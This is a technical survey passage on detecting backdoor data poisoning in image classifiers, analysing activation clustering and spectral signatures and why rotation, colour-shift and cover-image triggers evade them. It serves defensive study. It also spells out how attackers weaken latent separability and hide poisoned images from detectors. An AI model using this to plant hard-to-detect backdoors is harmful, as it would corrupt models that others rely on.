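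Exclusionary reclassification relies on the poisoned images having wrong labels. Chen and colleagues did not test clean-label poisoning, but the rule would probably fail there. If a dog image with a red square added is correctly labeled "dog", a model trained without it should still classify it as a dog, so the cluster would pass as legitimate. The rule also cannot correct a bad split. Suppose 10% of a class is poisoned, but k-means divides the class in half along some natural difference, such as light and dark backgrounds, and all the poisoned images fall in one half. They make up only a fifth of that half, so the ratio would be about 4 and the defender would keep the whole cluster.

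The extra training makes this rule take a lot of compute, and later comparisons often use a simpler one. Qi and colleagues remove every cluster that contains less than 35% of its class, as Tamang does, and *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) describes the method as removing the smaller cluster from any class whose activations form two clusters. A poor result for "activation clustering" in a later paper may therefore be weak evidence about the version that Chen and colleagues recommended.

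Chen and colleagues also suggest that a person look at the clusters before deleting anything. The defender can tile small copies of a cluster's images into a mosaic, or average them into a single picture. In one of their examples, the averages of the two clusters labeled 0 looked like a zero and a nine, so it was obvious which cluster was poisoned. This works well when the poisoned images come from a single other class.

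### What activation clustering achieved in 2018

For the digits, the trigger was a small pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner, and the attacker labelled each marked digit as the next one up. With 10% of each class poisoned, activation clustering correctly classified 99.97% of the images as poisoned or clean. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged images that were poisoned, was 99.96%. Clustering the raw pixels gave an accuracy of 58.6% and an F1 score of 15.8%, so activation clustering depends heavily on what the model has learned.

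On the traffic signs, the trigger was a picture of a Post-it note added to stop signs, which were then labelled as speed limits. The method found every poisoned image without a false alarm, with either 15% or 33% of the class poisoned. Chen and colleagues could not test smaller shares because they failed to install the backdoor with 10% or less. The method was also perfect on film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of positive reviews labelled as negative.

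The method might fail on a varied class, since k-means could separate the clean images from each other instead of from the poisoned ones. To test this, the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with images of 4s, 5s and 6s. Accuracy was still 99.9%. They also poisoned the class of warning signs, which includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights, with images of stop signs and speed limit signs. Accuracy for that class was 100%.

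Chen and colleagues think the method still worked because the model never had to learn to tell a 7 from an 8 once both had the same label. But the model did have to distinguish these digits from 4s, 5s and 6s, and the poisoned images stayed close to their original classes in representation space. This suggests that the method benefits from the poisoned images' original content as well as from the trigger.

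The defender can give the poisoned images their correct labels and continue training, instead of deleting them and retraining from scratch. On the digits, the continued training took 14 passes through the relabelled images, compared with 80 passes through the whole dataset for training from scratch. In a model trained with a third of the data poisoned, this method reduced the error rate on a test set of clean and poisoned images from 31–36% in each class to less than 2%.

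### Scoring images by a single direction

Spectral signatures scores each image instead of dividing the class into clusters. Tran and colleagues describe the following procedure.

1. Train a model on the suspect data and choose a layer. For each of the *n* images in a class, compute the representation *R*(*x*ᵢ).
2. Compute the average representation of the class, *R̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *R*(*x*ᵢ), and subtract it from each image's representation. The results are the rows of a matrix *M*.
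3. Find the top right singular vector of *M*, called *v*. It is the direction, with length 1, along which the images of the class differ most.
4. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̂*) · *v*)². This measures how far the image lies from the class average along *v*, and squaring treats both sides of the average alike.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images from the class. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender expects in the dataset.

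The defender repeats steps 1 to 5 for every class, using the same trained model, and then trains a new model from scratch on the remaining images.

The method relies on the trigger strongly affecting the representation. To classify a marked plane as a bird, the model has to give the mark more weight than the wings and the sky. Tran and colleagues argue that training therefore amplifies the trigger's signal from layer to layer, until it shifts the representations of all the poisoned images far in roughly the same direction.

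A little algebra shows why *v* tends to point in this direction. Suppose that a share ε of the class is poisoned. Let Δ be the difference between the average representation of the clean images and that of the poisoned ones, and let Σ_D and Σ_W be the covariance matrices of the two groups, which describe how much each group varies in every direction. The covariance matrix of the whole class is then

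(1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms are the variation within each group. The last term adds variation along the line between the two averages, and it is present only because the class contains two groups. If it is large enough, the class varies most along that line.

The poisoned images must also score higher than the clean ones, which they do because they are a minority. With 10% of the class poisoned, the class average is nine times further from the average poisoned image than from the average clean one, and squaring these distances makes the ratio 81. As the poisoned share grows, the class average moves towards the poisoned images and the difference in scores shrinks. At 50%, both groups are equally far from the class average, so their scores no longer separate them.

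Tamang's experiments on CIFAR-10 show this decline. He measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC fell from 0.93 at a poisoning rate of 1% to 0.81 at 5% and 0.55 at 10%, where half the target class was poisoned.

Tran and colleagues tried two simpler scores, the length of each representation and its position along a random direction. These worked less well because the scores of clean and poisoned images overlapped too much.

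### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Let *D* be the distribution of clean representations, *W* the distribution of poisoned ones, and μ_F the average of the mixture of the two, in which a share ε, less than half, comes from *W*. They call *D* and *W* ε-spectrally separable if there is a cut-off *t* > 0 such that

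Pr[ |(*X* − μ_F) · *v*| > *t* ] < ε for *X* drawn from *D*, and

Pr[ |(*X* − μ_F) · *v*| < *t* ] < ε for *X* drawn from *W*.

Less than a fraction ε of the clean images are above the cut-off, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images are below it.

The theorem states that this holds if the two averages, μ_D and μ_W, are far enough apart. Suppose that neither group has a variance greater than σ² in any direction. The groups are ε-spectrally separable if

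‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε.

If 10% of the class is poisoned, the averages must be at least 7.7σ apart, where σ is the largest standard deviation either group can have in any direction. If only 1% is poisoned, they must be more than 24σ apart. A few poisoned images add little to the overall variation of the class, so each has to differ more from the clean images.

If the averages are this far apart, the variation between the groups dominates, and at least two thirds of the squared distance between the averages lies along *v*. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its average, then ensures that few images from either group fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. This proof is for idealised distributions. For a finite set of images, the paper replaces the 6 with a 10, assumes that ε is below a quarter, and requires enough images for the number of dimensions.

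The condition is sufficient, but measurements in the paper suggest that it isn't necessary. When the researchers added marked planes to the class "bird", the average representation moved by 6.2. The top singular value of *M* rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the next one rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. If they added 500 planes to the 5,000 birds, the averages of the clean and poisoned images were about 68 apart, or 4,600 when squared. The clean birds had a variance of about 1,194²/5,000, or 285, in their most variable direction, so the theorem would require a squared distance of at least 18,800. The actual squared distance was about a quarter of that, but the method still removed nearly all the poisoned images in attacks of this size.

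### Removing one and a half times as many

If a class has 4,500 clean and 500 poisoned images, and the defender knows that at most 500 are poisoned, the rule removes the 750 images with the highest scores. At best, it removes all 500 poisoned images and 250 clean ones, which are 5.6% of the clean images in the class. At worst, all 750 are clean, so the defender loses a sixth of the clean images and the poisoned share of the class rises from 10% to 11.8%.

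The worst case can happen, as it did in most of the hidden-trigger tests mentioned earlier.

The theorem rules this out when its condition holds, but its guarantee is weaker than Tran and colleagues suggest. They write that removing the top-scoring share ε is essentially guaranteed to remove all the poisoned images. However, their definition allows up to 449 of the 4,500 clean images to lie beyond the cut-off and score higher than every poisoned image. The 750 removed images would then include only 301 of the 500 poisoned ones. The method did much better than this in their experiments.

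The defender does not know which class is the target, so the rule removes 750 images from every other class as well. In a ten-class dataset like CIFAR-10, that is another 6,750 clean images. Even if the method finds every poisoned image, it discards about 7,000 of the 49,500 clean ones, or 14%.

The method discards a larger share of the data when there are more classes. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, removing 1.5 times the number of poisoned images from each of ten classes discards 4.5% of the data. With the 43 classes of the GTSRB traffic signs, it would discard about 19%. In Qi and colleagues' tests on GTSRB at this rate, the method discarded 17.8% of the clean images.

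The rule also removes images when none are poisoned. Qi and colleagues found that, on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, spectral signatures discarded 15% of the images and reduced the retrained model's accuracy from 92.0% to 90.9%.

### What the defender must know in advance

Neither method requires a clean reference set or knowledge of the trigger or target class. However, spectral signatures requires an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) points out that defenders seldom have one. If the defender in the example assumed a maximum of 300, the rule would remove 450 images, leaving at least 50 poisoned ones even if the scores ranked every poisoned image above the clean ones. A very high limit avoids this but removes more clean images.

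Researchers who test the method must also choose a limit. Qi and colleagues base it on the true number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not know. *PiDAn* and *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* instead remove a fixed 15%. Detection rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

In activation clustering, the defender needs less information with exclusionary reclassification, because a threshold of 1 worked in all of Chen and colleagues' tests. With the size rule, the defender must estimate the largest share of a class that could be poisoned. The silhouette rule also assumes the poisoned images are a minority of their class, since the defender removes the smaller cluster.

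### What spectral signatures achieved in 2018

Tran and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 with a residual network, a common type of image classifier. In each attack, they put a trigger on images from one class, such as horses, and labelled them as a target class, such as deer. The trigger was a single coloured pixel, an X shape or an L shape. They then added 250 or 500 of these images to the 5,000 clean images of the target class.

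They report 18 attacks with 500 poisoned images and 18 with 250. With 500, the method left at most 7 poisoned images in the data, so it removed at least 98.6% of them. With 250, it left 10 or fewer in 15 attacks, and 14, 24 and 57 in the other three. The two attacks with the most remaining images also had the weakest backdoors, which worked 83% and 74% of the time. This fits the argument that the method detects the trigger by the strength of its signal.

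After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points above that of a model trained on clean data. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%, so discarding thousands of clean images did little visible harm. The paper does not report a false positive rate, although the removal rule largely determines it.

VGG, a different type of network, gave similar results, with at most 23 of 500 poisoned images left. In many cases, 250 poisoned images were too few to install a backdoor in it. *SPECTRE* (2021), which introduced a successor to spectral signatures, also describes the method as working when there are about 512 or more poisoned images.

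Tran and colleagues note that their method depends on poisoned images differing from clean ones much more than clean ones differ from each other. To test this, they merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class and added marked cars labelled as pets. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight attacks. When they instead labelled marked pets as cars, at most six poisoned images remained.

One peer reviewer for NIPS (2018), where the paper appeared, still objected that the researchers had not checked whether harmless outliers or very distinct groups within a class could mislead the method. The pets experiment addresses only part of this objection, because cats and dogs were equally numerous and so neither resembled a small group of outliers the way a few tilted photographs in a class of upright ones might.

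All the image triggers in the two papers were patches: inverted pixels in a corner, a Post-it note, a single pixel, an X and an L. Neither paper tested a rotation, a warp, a colour shift or compression. Even the smallest patches may be hard for some detectors. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as an example of an attack whose poisoned images do not separate well from clean ones, although Tran and colleagues removed most of the images with such a trigger.

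## Why would a transform be harder to find than a patch?

Unlike a patch, which adds something to a picture, a rotation or colour shift changes what is already there, and clean photographs vary in the same way. Activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on latent separability, so they can find a transform trigger only if the poisoned images still form a separate group in the model's latent space.

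### What latent separability requires

Qi and colleagues state the assumption in terms of one set of representations per class. If *f*(*x*) is the representation of an image *x*, the set for all the training images with the label *c* is

*H*(*c*) = { *f*(*x*ᵢ) : *y*ᵢ = *c* }.

Latent separability requires the target class's latent representations to form two clusters, one clean and one poisoned, and those of every other class to form only one. The detector misses the poisoned images if the target class does not split, and it flags clean images if another class does. A transform could cause both problems, since a class with a few steeply tilted but correctly labelled photographs might form two clusters without any poisoning.

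The latent separability assumption held for six attacks that Qi and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images each. They calculated silhouette scores of 0.26 to 0.47 for the true division into clean and poisoned images, which a real defender does not have. None of the six triggers was a rotation, a warp, a colour shift or compression. They also showed that an attacker can weaken the separation by designing the poisoning to do so.

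There is less evidence for transforms, and some of it conflicts. Qi and colleagues also plotted the representations of images with the WaNet warp. With ordinary training, they had to poison 2% of the data to get a reasonably effective backdoor, and at that rate the clean and poisoned images formed visibly separate groups. *FLARE* (2024) presents similar plots for a poisoning rate of 10%, where the warped images do not clearly separate from the clean ones at most layers.

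However, the two attacks differed. The *FLARE* experiment used an all-to-all attack, in which the wrong label depends on the image's original class as well as the trigger. This can't be the whole explanation, because images poisoned with a patch in the same kind of attack did separate at some shallow and middle layers, though less so at deeper ones. The evidence on separation in both papers also comes from t-SNE plots, which reduce a representation to two dimensions while keeping similar images close together. The width of a gap in such a plot is not a reliable measurement.

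Detection also depends on chance. Wu and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same rotated images with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which controls things like the model's starting weights. For both traffic signs and faces, they could separate the poisoned images clearly in one model but not in the other.

### Does the trigger outweigh the rest of the image?

One of the two explanations Qi and colleagues give for latent separability is that the trigger dominates the representation, which sets the poisoned images apart from clean ones. Tran and colleagues had already made this argument for spectral signatures.

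There is good evidence for this with patches. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) added a small box to 200 traffic signs from a single class, or 0.5% of the training set. The trained model assigned 99.6% of triggered signs from that class to the target class, and 54.6% of triggered signs across all classes. When the researchers pasted the box onto random images that belonged to no class, the model assigned 98.7% of them to the target class, so the box needed little else in the image to trigger the backdoor.

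Part of this argument should also apply to transforms. A model that classifies a tilted stop sign as a speed limit sign still has to override the evidence from the octagonal shape and the word "STOP", so its representation of the image must contain a signal strong enough to do that.

Tang's team could show a model the box on its own, but a tilt can't be shown without an object that is tilted. The model has to detect the tilt from the edges and letters of the sign, so its signal for the trigger is likely to be mixed with its features for the object and may differ between kinds of sign. If so, poisoned images from many classes would move in different directions instead of all moving in one. This would fit the earlier finding that a rotation backdoor for every kind of sign needs far more poisoned images than one for stop signs alone.

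A test of STRIP, a run-time filter, also suggests that rotation dominates the model's prediction less than a patch does. STRIP blends clean images into the input and flags the input if the prediction stays the same, as it should when a trigger dominates. Wu and colleagues set it to flag 10% of clean images. It then caught about 10% of the rotated traffic signs, which is no better than chance, and at most 2% of the rotated faces. They suspect that blending in an upright image destroys the features that reveal the rotation.

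### Does the model learn a separate rule?

Qi and colleagues' second explanation is that the model learns a shortcut. It learns to recognise dogs and horses from their features, and separately learns that a red square means "dog". The red-square rule uses none of the animal's features, so the model need not represent images with the square the same way as real dogs.

Whether this applies to a transform probably depends on the traces the transform leaves. Compression adds fine artefacts, and a carelessly rotated image has black corners. A network can detect these without recognising the object, much as it detects a patch. Similarly, WaNet's networks at first learned the pixel-level traces of the warping software. Poisoned images with such traces should separate well from clean images, particularly if no clean image has them.

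Wu and colleagues removed the most obvious trace by filling the corners of the rotated images with real background. Their models then had to rely more on the tilt itself, which a model must also handle to recognise ordinary signs that lean a little. The backdoor and the normal task therefore share features, which weakens the case that the model learns them as two separate rules.

Tang and colleagues describe representations in a way that makes the difference clearer. They write the representation of an image from class *t* as

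*r* = μₜ + ε,

where μₜ is the identity of the class and ε is the variation between its images. In face recognition, the identity includes features such as eye colour, while the variation includes pose, expression and lighting. They assume that this variation has the same distribution in every class. A red square is not part of the normal variation, but tilt and lighting are. A transform trigger may therefore move poisoned images along directions in which clean images already vary.

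### Clean images that carry the trigger

The rule "tilted means speed limit" is useful to the model only if it is rarely wrong. Cover images are tilted but keep their correct labels, so they make the rule wrong more often. The model then has to use the object as well as the trigger, which makes the poisoned images harder to distinguish from clean ones.

Tang and colleagues saw this when they plotted the target class along the two directions in which it varied most. The clean and poisoned images formed separate groups without cover images, but mingled when cover images were included.

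On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues found that spectral signatures removed 98% of the poisoned images in an ordinary patch attack, but 63% in an attack that used cover images and a different patch. For activation clustering, the share fell from 100% to 33%. The groups had not merged completely, though. With cover images, the silhouette score was still 0.29, and a later detector removed all of the poisoned images.

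Clean data may already contain cover images for a transform trigger, whereas an attacker using a patch trigger has to plant them. For example, every correctly labelled photograph of a leaning sign works as a cover image for a rotation of about the same angle. But these images also weaken the backdoor, as they probably did with the 15-degree trigger, so hiding among them makes the attack somewhat less reliable.

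The rotation attack by Xu and colleagues avoids this trade-off because its cover images are all rotated by less than the trigger angle. Detectors that examine representations should find it hard to catch, but Xu and colleagues tested neither activation clustering nor spectral signatures.

### How natural variation can hide the poisoned images

For spectral signatures to work, the poisoned images have to make their class vary more along their own direction than along any other.

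A simplified version of the earlier covariance formula shows when they do. Let *e* be the poisoned share of the class and *d* the distance between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one. Suppose that both groups have the same variance, *s*², along the line between these averages. The variance of the whole class along that line is then

*s*² + *e*(1 − *e*)*d*².

If *s*² is 1, *e* is 0.05 and *d* is 6, this comes to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36, or 2.71. Suppose the clean images also differ in some unrelated way, such as having light or dark backgrounds. If the variance from this is 2, and no other direction has more, the most variable direction still points toward the poisoned images. If it is 4, the method scores images by their backgrounds, and the scores contain no information about the poison. For the method to work in that case, the poisoned images would have to be about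 8 away from the clean ones instead of 6, or make up just over 9% of the class instead of 5%.

Tran and colleagues' published measurements for marked planes labelled as birds pass this test. If there were 500 planes among 5,000 birds, the gap between the two groups added about 380 to the variance. The variance along the clean birds' most variable direction was only about 285, so the planes determined the top direction. With 250 planes at the same distance, the gap would have added only about 210, and the outcome would have depended on how much the birds varied along the line between the groups.

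According to *SPECTRE*, the direction of greatest variance often fails to separate poisoned images from clean ones, even when the trigger is a patch. In one attack with 250 poisoned images, the two groups were indistinguishable along the top two directions but separated along others with less variance. Later detectors therefore rescale the representations before scoring them. In one set of tests with between 64 and 256 poisoned images, the spectral signatures defence removed clean images, and the retrained model responded to the trigger more often than a model trained with no defence.

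Clean images that vary in tilt, colour or compression could also make the trigger harder to find. For instance, differences in lighting or compression could increase the variance along directions unrelated to the trigger, as the backgrounds did in the example.

Natural variation could also lie along the same line as the trigger. The method would then find the right direction, but the scores of clean and poisoned images would overlap. In a class of 1,000 images, with 50 of them poisoned and *d* at 6 as before, a defender might flag every image more than 3 from the class average along that line. If both groups follow bell curves and *s*² is 1, this flags all 50 poisoned images and about 4 clean ones. If natural tilt raises *s*² to 4, it flags about 46 poisoned images and 131 clean ones, or almost three clean images for every poisoned one. Many of those clean images would be the most tilted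 photographs in the class.

Or the model might learn to ignore the variation. Training on many leaning signs with correct labels could lead it to represent leaning and upright signs alike, which would reduce *d*. In the example, reducing *d* from 6 to 4 lowers the variance along the line from 2.71 to 1.76, so even a natural variance of 2 would hide the poisoned images.

All of this is inferred from the formula and needs to be checked by measurement. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues report *d*, *s*² or the largest natural variance for a transform trigger. Researchers who know which images they poisoned could easily calculate all three.

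The "pets" experiment by Tran and colleagues does not settle the question, because the poisoned cars had a coloured mark that no clean cat or dog had.

### What random rotation does to a rotation backdoor

Many training procedures use data augmentation, which randomly alters each image every time the model trains on it, for instance by flipping or cropping it, and leaves the label unchanged. This helps the model handle variation in the images it processes after deployment. Random rotation directly affects a rotation trigger because it trains the model on tilted images with correct labels, so the defender is in effect adding cover images.

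Wu and colleagues trained models on poisoned data while rotating every image by a random angle of up to 15, 30 or 45 degrees in either direction. The poisoned images came from many classes and made up 1% of the training set. The table shows how often the trigger worked at the attacker's chosen angle.

| Data | Random rotation | 15° trigger | 30° trigger | 45° trigger | 90° trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
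| Traffic signs | None | 57.7% | 79.5% | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | ±15° | 1.1% | 59.5% | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Traffic signs | ±30° | 0.7% | 1.0% | 52.1% | 82.3% |
| Traffic signs | ±45° | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 73.6% |
| Faces | None | 56.4% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Faces | ±15° | 33.5% | 88.2% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Faces | ±30° | 2.8% | 53.1% | 95.9% | 99.8% |
| Faces | ±45° | 1.3% | 22.5% | 58.4% | 99.5% |

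On traffic signs, random rotation almost eliminated the backdoor when its range included the trigger angle. When the attacker had poisoned only stop signs, attack success fell to zero. The rotation did little harm to accuracy on ordinary signs, which stayed above 96% in every case.

Random rotation worked less well as a defense on faces. With rotations of up to 45 degrees, the 45-degree trigger still succeeded 58.4% of the time and the 30-degree trigger 22.5%.

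Random rotation by angles well below the trigger angle did little to stop the attack, and sometimes helped it. When only stop signs were poisoned, random rotation of up to 30 degrees raised the success rate of the 90-degree trigger from 86.3% to 97.4%.

These figures cover only the angle the attacker chose. For traffic signs, Wu and colleagues also tested the models at angles through the full circle and counted an angle as vulnerable if the attack worked at least half the time. Without augmentation, a model with a 30-degree trigger was vulnerable at 25–45 degrees. Augmentation with random rotations of up to 45 degrees moved this range to 65–80 degrees, where the attack still worked up to about 60% of the time. With a 90-degree trigger, the same augmentation widened the vulnerable range from 75–110 degrees to 60–135 degrees.

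This happens because the augmentation rotates the poisoned images as well as the clean ones. If most clean signs start out roughly upright, random rotation of up to 45 degrees spreads them between about −45 and 45 degrees, and spreads signs poisoned at 30 degrees between −15 and 75. Up to 45 degrees, there are far more clean signs than poisoned ones, so the model learns the correct labels. Between 45 and 75 degrees, nearly all the signs are poisoned. Signs poisoned at 90 degrees end up between 45 and 135 degrees, where there are almost no clean ones, so the model learns to respond to a wider range of angles. These ranges are close to the measured ones.

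Random rotation through the full circle leaves no such gap, and it reduced attack success to about zero at every trigger angle. But orientation carries meaning on many road signs. After half a turn, a left arrow points right and a 6 becomes a 9, so a model that learns to ignore rotation can no longer tell them apart. Wu and colleagues say this kind of training usually lowers clean accuracy, especially on traffic signs, but they give no figure.

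Augmentation also gave much less protection to the object detector that learned to label tilted bottles as people. With random rotation of up to 45 degrees, the 15-degree trigger still worked 94.2% of the time, down from 99.0%. The share of upright bottles that the model recognised fell from 69.0% to 28.3%. Wu and colleagues think the trigger survives because the augmentation rotates the whole picture, whereas the attacker rotates only the bottle. The model can still compare the bottle's angle with its surroundings.

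Augmentation does not necessarily stop other transforms either. Jiang and colleagues' uniform colour shift, for example, largely survived random changes of hue and saturation. As with rotation, the defender would need to know roughly which transform to expect and how strong it might be.

### Which model should the detector inspect?

Defenders usually train one model to find the poisoned images and another to deploy, and the two do not need the same augmentation. Strong augmentation can prevent a backdoor in the deployed model, but in the first model it may remove the signal that detection depends on, because these detection methods look for traces of a backdoor the model has already learned.

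Qi and colleagues found that augmentation can significantly change a defence's results, so they trained models with and without it and reported whichever result was better for the defence. Their detection rates are therefore upper bounds, because a real defender does not know which images are poisoned and cannot tell which model gave the better result. Their standard augmentation was flipping and cropping for CIFAR-10, but random rotation for traffic signs. This difference alone could make the same detector perform very differently on the two datasets when the trigger is a rotation.

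A model that has not learned the backdoor might still reveal some of the poisoned images. If a tilted stop sign is labelled as a speed limit, the model may represent it much like any other stop sign, so it would stand out among the real speed limit signs. This method relies on the label being wrong, so it would not help against clean-label poisoning. It could also fail if the model memorises the wrong labels.

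Augmentation that only moves the vulnerable range could mislead a defender more than no augmentation. After training with random rotation, the model with the 30-degree trigger hardly responded at 30 degrees but did respond between 65 and 80 degrees. A detector normally examines the training images as they are stored, with the poisoned signs at 30 degrees. The backdoor is mostly inactive at that angle, so the representations may look normal even though the attack still works at other angles. Wu and colleagues report no representations for models trained with augmentation, so this too needs testing. A defender could check by rotating the training images to several angles before recording their representations, and by testing the final model at angles across the full 360 degrees.

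## How did the two methods do against rotated images and similar triggers?

Wu and colleagues' paper on rotation has the most detailed test of the two methods on a transform trigger. They ran activation clustering and spectral signatures on images of traffic signs and faces, with rotations of 45 and 90 degrees as triggers. They used the version of the attack meant to work on any sign or face.

The researchers added 118 rotated traffic signs, all labelled as the 20 km/h speed limit, to 39,211 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 0.30%. For faces, they added ten rotated photographs to 10,000, a rate of 0.10%. The face model was VGGFace, an existing face-recognition network that they trained further on their own data. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 62% to 65% of the rotated signs and about 95% of the rotated faces.

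The rates in this table are the reported averages. The numbers of images follow from those rates and the sizes of the datasets.

| Data | Trigger | Method | Detection rate | False positive rate | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 45° | Spectral signatures | 76.75% | 17.80% | 91 of 118 | 6,980 |
| Traffic signs | 90° | Spectral signatures | 74.70% | 17.81% | 88 of 118 | 6,980 |
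| Traffic signs | 45° | Activation clustering | 79.82% | 39.91% | 94 of 118 | 15,650 |
| Traffic signs | 90° | Activation clustering | 59.49% | 38.35% | 70 of 118 | 15,040 |
| Faces | 45° | Spectral signatures | 4.00% | 15.01% | 0.4 of 10 | 1,500 |
| Faces | 90° | Spectral signatures | 40.00% | 14.97% | 4 of 10 | 1,500 |
| Faces | 45° | Activation clustering | 76.00% | 13.98% | 7.6 of 10 | 1,400 |
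| Faces | 90° | Activation clustering | 40.00% | 13.94% | 4 of 10 | 1,390 |

Both methods discarded far more clean images than poisoned ones. On traffic signs, spectral signatures discarded nearly 80 clean images for every poisoned one, and activation clustering discarded between 166 and 214. On faces, the best ratio was about 180 to one and the worst was more than 3,700 to one. Wu and colleagues do not report how accurate the retrained models were on clean images. They also do not report which clean images the methods removed, so we can't tell whether the methods were more likely to remove signs that naturally lean.

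The researchers do not say which rule they used to decide whether a cluster was poisoned, but the false positive rates rule out the common 35% threshold. With that threshold, activation clustering could hardly have discarded more than 35% of the clean signs in total, but it discarded 38% to 40%.

### What random removal would have caught

A detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the target class the method removed. A defender who deletes half of a class at random will catch about half of its poisoned images.

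The calculation is simplest for faces. The spectral signatures rule removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned images from every class, or 15 photographs from each of 100 people. The false positive rates calculated from this total of 1,500 match the reported ones to within 0.02 percentage points. The target class contained about 110 photographs, ten of them poisoned, so removing 15 at random would catch 14% of the poisoned ones on average.

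With the 45-degree trigger, spectral signatures caught only 4% of the poisoned photographs, worse than random removal. If that figure is an average over five training runs, the method found two of 50, whereas random removal would have found about seven. This could happen if the photographs in the class differ most in some way unrelated to rotation, and the poisoned ones are close to average in that respect.

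For traffic signs, the same rule would remove 177 images per class. Wu and colleagues do not give the size of the target class, but the 20 km/h sign is one of the rarest in GTSRB, with about 210 training images in the standard version. If the class had 210 clean images, the 118 poisoned signs made up 36% of its 328 images, and removing 177 at random would catch about 64 of the poisoned signs (54%). Spectral signatures found about 91 with the 45-degree trigger.

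The 54% is only an estimate. Removing 177 images from all 43 classes would give a false positive rate of about 19%, but the reported rate is 17.8%, so the researchers probably removed fewer images from some classes. If they never removed more than half of a class, for example, random removal would catch 50%. Even if the target class had twice as many clean images as assumed, random removal would still catch a third.

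The 77% detection rate on signs is therefore much weaker than it looks. The 40% rate on faces with the 90-degree trigger is low, but it is nearly three times what random removal would achieve.

Activation clustering has no exact baseline, because the paper does not give the share of the target class that the method removed. As a rough guide, it removed about 40% of traffic signs and 14% of faces overall. With the 45-degree trigger, its detection rates of 80% and 76% are well above those levels. With the 90-degree trigger, its 59% on traffic signs is much less impressive, because it is closer to the 40% removed overall.

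### All or nothing

Detection rates also varied widely between random seeds, which the averages don't show. With the 90-degree trigger on faces, spectral signatures found no poisoned photographs in three of five runs. Since the average was 40%, it must have found all ten in each of the other two. The probability of catching all ten by removing 15 photographs at random is less than one in ten billion, so the method did detect the rotation in those two runs.

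After removal and retraining, the attack success rate averaged about 57%, down from 95.9%. This is close to the 57.5% average we would expect if the backdoor kept its full strength in the three failed runs and disappeared in the other two.

Spectral signatures gave steadier results on traffic signs. The method removed about three quarters of the poisoned images in every run, but the backdoor still worked about 42% of the time after retraining, a drop of only 20 to 23 percentage points. About 27 poisoned signs remained, and the defence had also removed much of the small target class. If the class started with 210 clean images, the remaining poisoned signs made up about 17% of what was left of it. In the 2018 experiments by Tran and colleagues, the poisoned share after removal was at most about 1%.

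For activation clustering on traffic signs, the paper's text and table are inconsistent. According to the text, the method caught more than 98% of the poisoned signs in four runs with the 90-degree trigger and none in the fifth. Those runs would average at least 78%, but the table gives 59.49%. The description better fits the table's figure for the 45-degree trigger, 79.82%, since four runs at 99.8% and one at zero would average about that much.

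The text also gives an average attack success rate of about 15% after removal, which supports four successes and one failure. One failed run that left the backdoor at its original 65% would add 13 points to the average, while two would add 26. The text most likely gives the wrong angle, although the mistake could instead be in the table entry for 90 degrees. If that entry is correct, it suggests about three successes and two failures.

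Such extreme results are not surprising for a method that deletes whole clusters. If k-means puts nearly all the poisoned images into one cluster, the defender removes either nearly all of them or almost none. The defender could easily keep the wrong cluster here, since the class has 118 poisoned and 210 clean signs. If just 47 clean signs were grouped with all the poisoned ones, that cluster would be the larger of the two, and a rule that deletes the smaller cluster would keep every poisoned image.

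Five runs are also too few to measure how often the method succeeds. Picking one of the two clusters at random would give the right answer in at least four of five runs 19% of the time.

A real defender cannot tell a successful run from a failed one, but could train several models and delete every image that any of them flags. On faces with the 90-degree trigger, this would have caught all ten poisoned photographs, because two of the five models flagged them. It would also delete more clean images. If each model independently flagged a random 15% of the dataset, the five together would flag 56%, though the figure would be lower if they tended to flag the same photographs. Deleting only the images that most of the models flag would remove fewer clean images, but would miss the poisoned ones. Wu and colleagues tested neither option.

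### How much of this is due to rotation?

Wu and colleagues' results show that the two methods are unreliable in this setting. But they did not run the methods on a patch attack with the same data and poisoning rates, so it is unclear how much of the problem comes from the trigger.

On traffic signs, the size of the target class probably matters a lot. Spectral signatures works best when the poisoned images are a small minority. If they make up 36% of a class instead of 10%, the squared ratio of the poisoned group's distance from the class average to the clean group's falls from 81 to about three. Tamang's tests showed a similar decline with an ordinary white square, so a patch might also have been hard to find in this class.

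The stronger versions of the rotation attack would be an even bigger problem for both methods, which assume that the poisoned images are a minority of the class. At a poisoning rate of 1%, about 396 rotated signs would join the 210 clean ones and make up 65% of the class. At 3%, they would make up 85%. Neither method could work as intended at these rates, whatever the trigger.

The faces do not have this problem, since only 9% of the target class was poisoned. But that was only ten photographs, whereas Tran and colleagues had at least 250 poisoned images in each test. With about 110 photographs in the class, a few unusual clean ones could easily change the direction in which the class varies most. The small amount of data may therefore partly explain the poor results on faces.

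However, the angles used should have made detection easier, since hardly any clean signs lean by 45 or 90 degrees. Wu and colleagues did not test the two methods at 15 degrees, where a detector would probably do worse.

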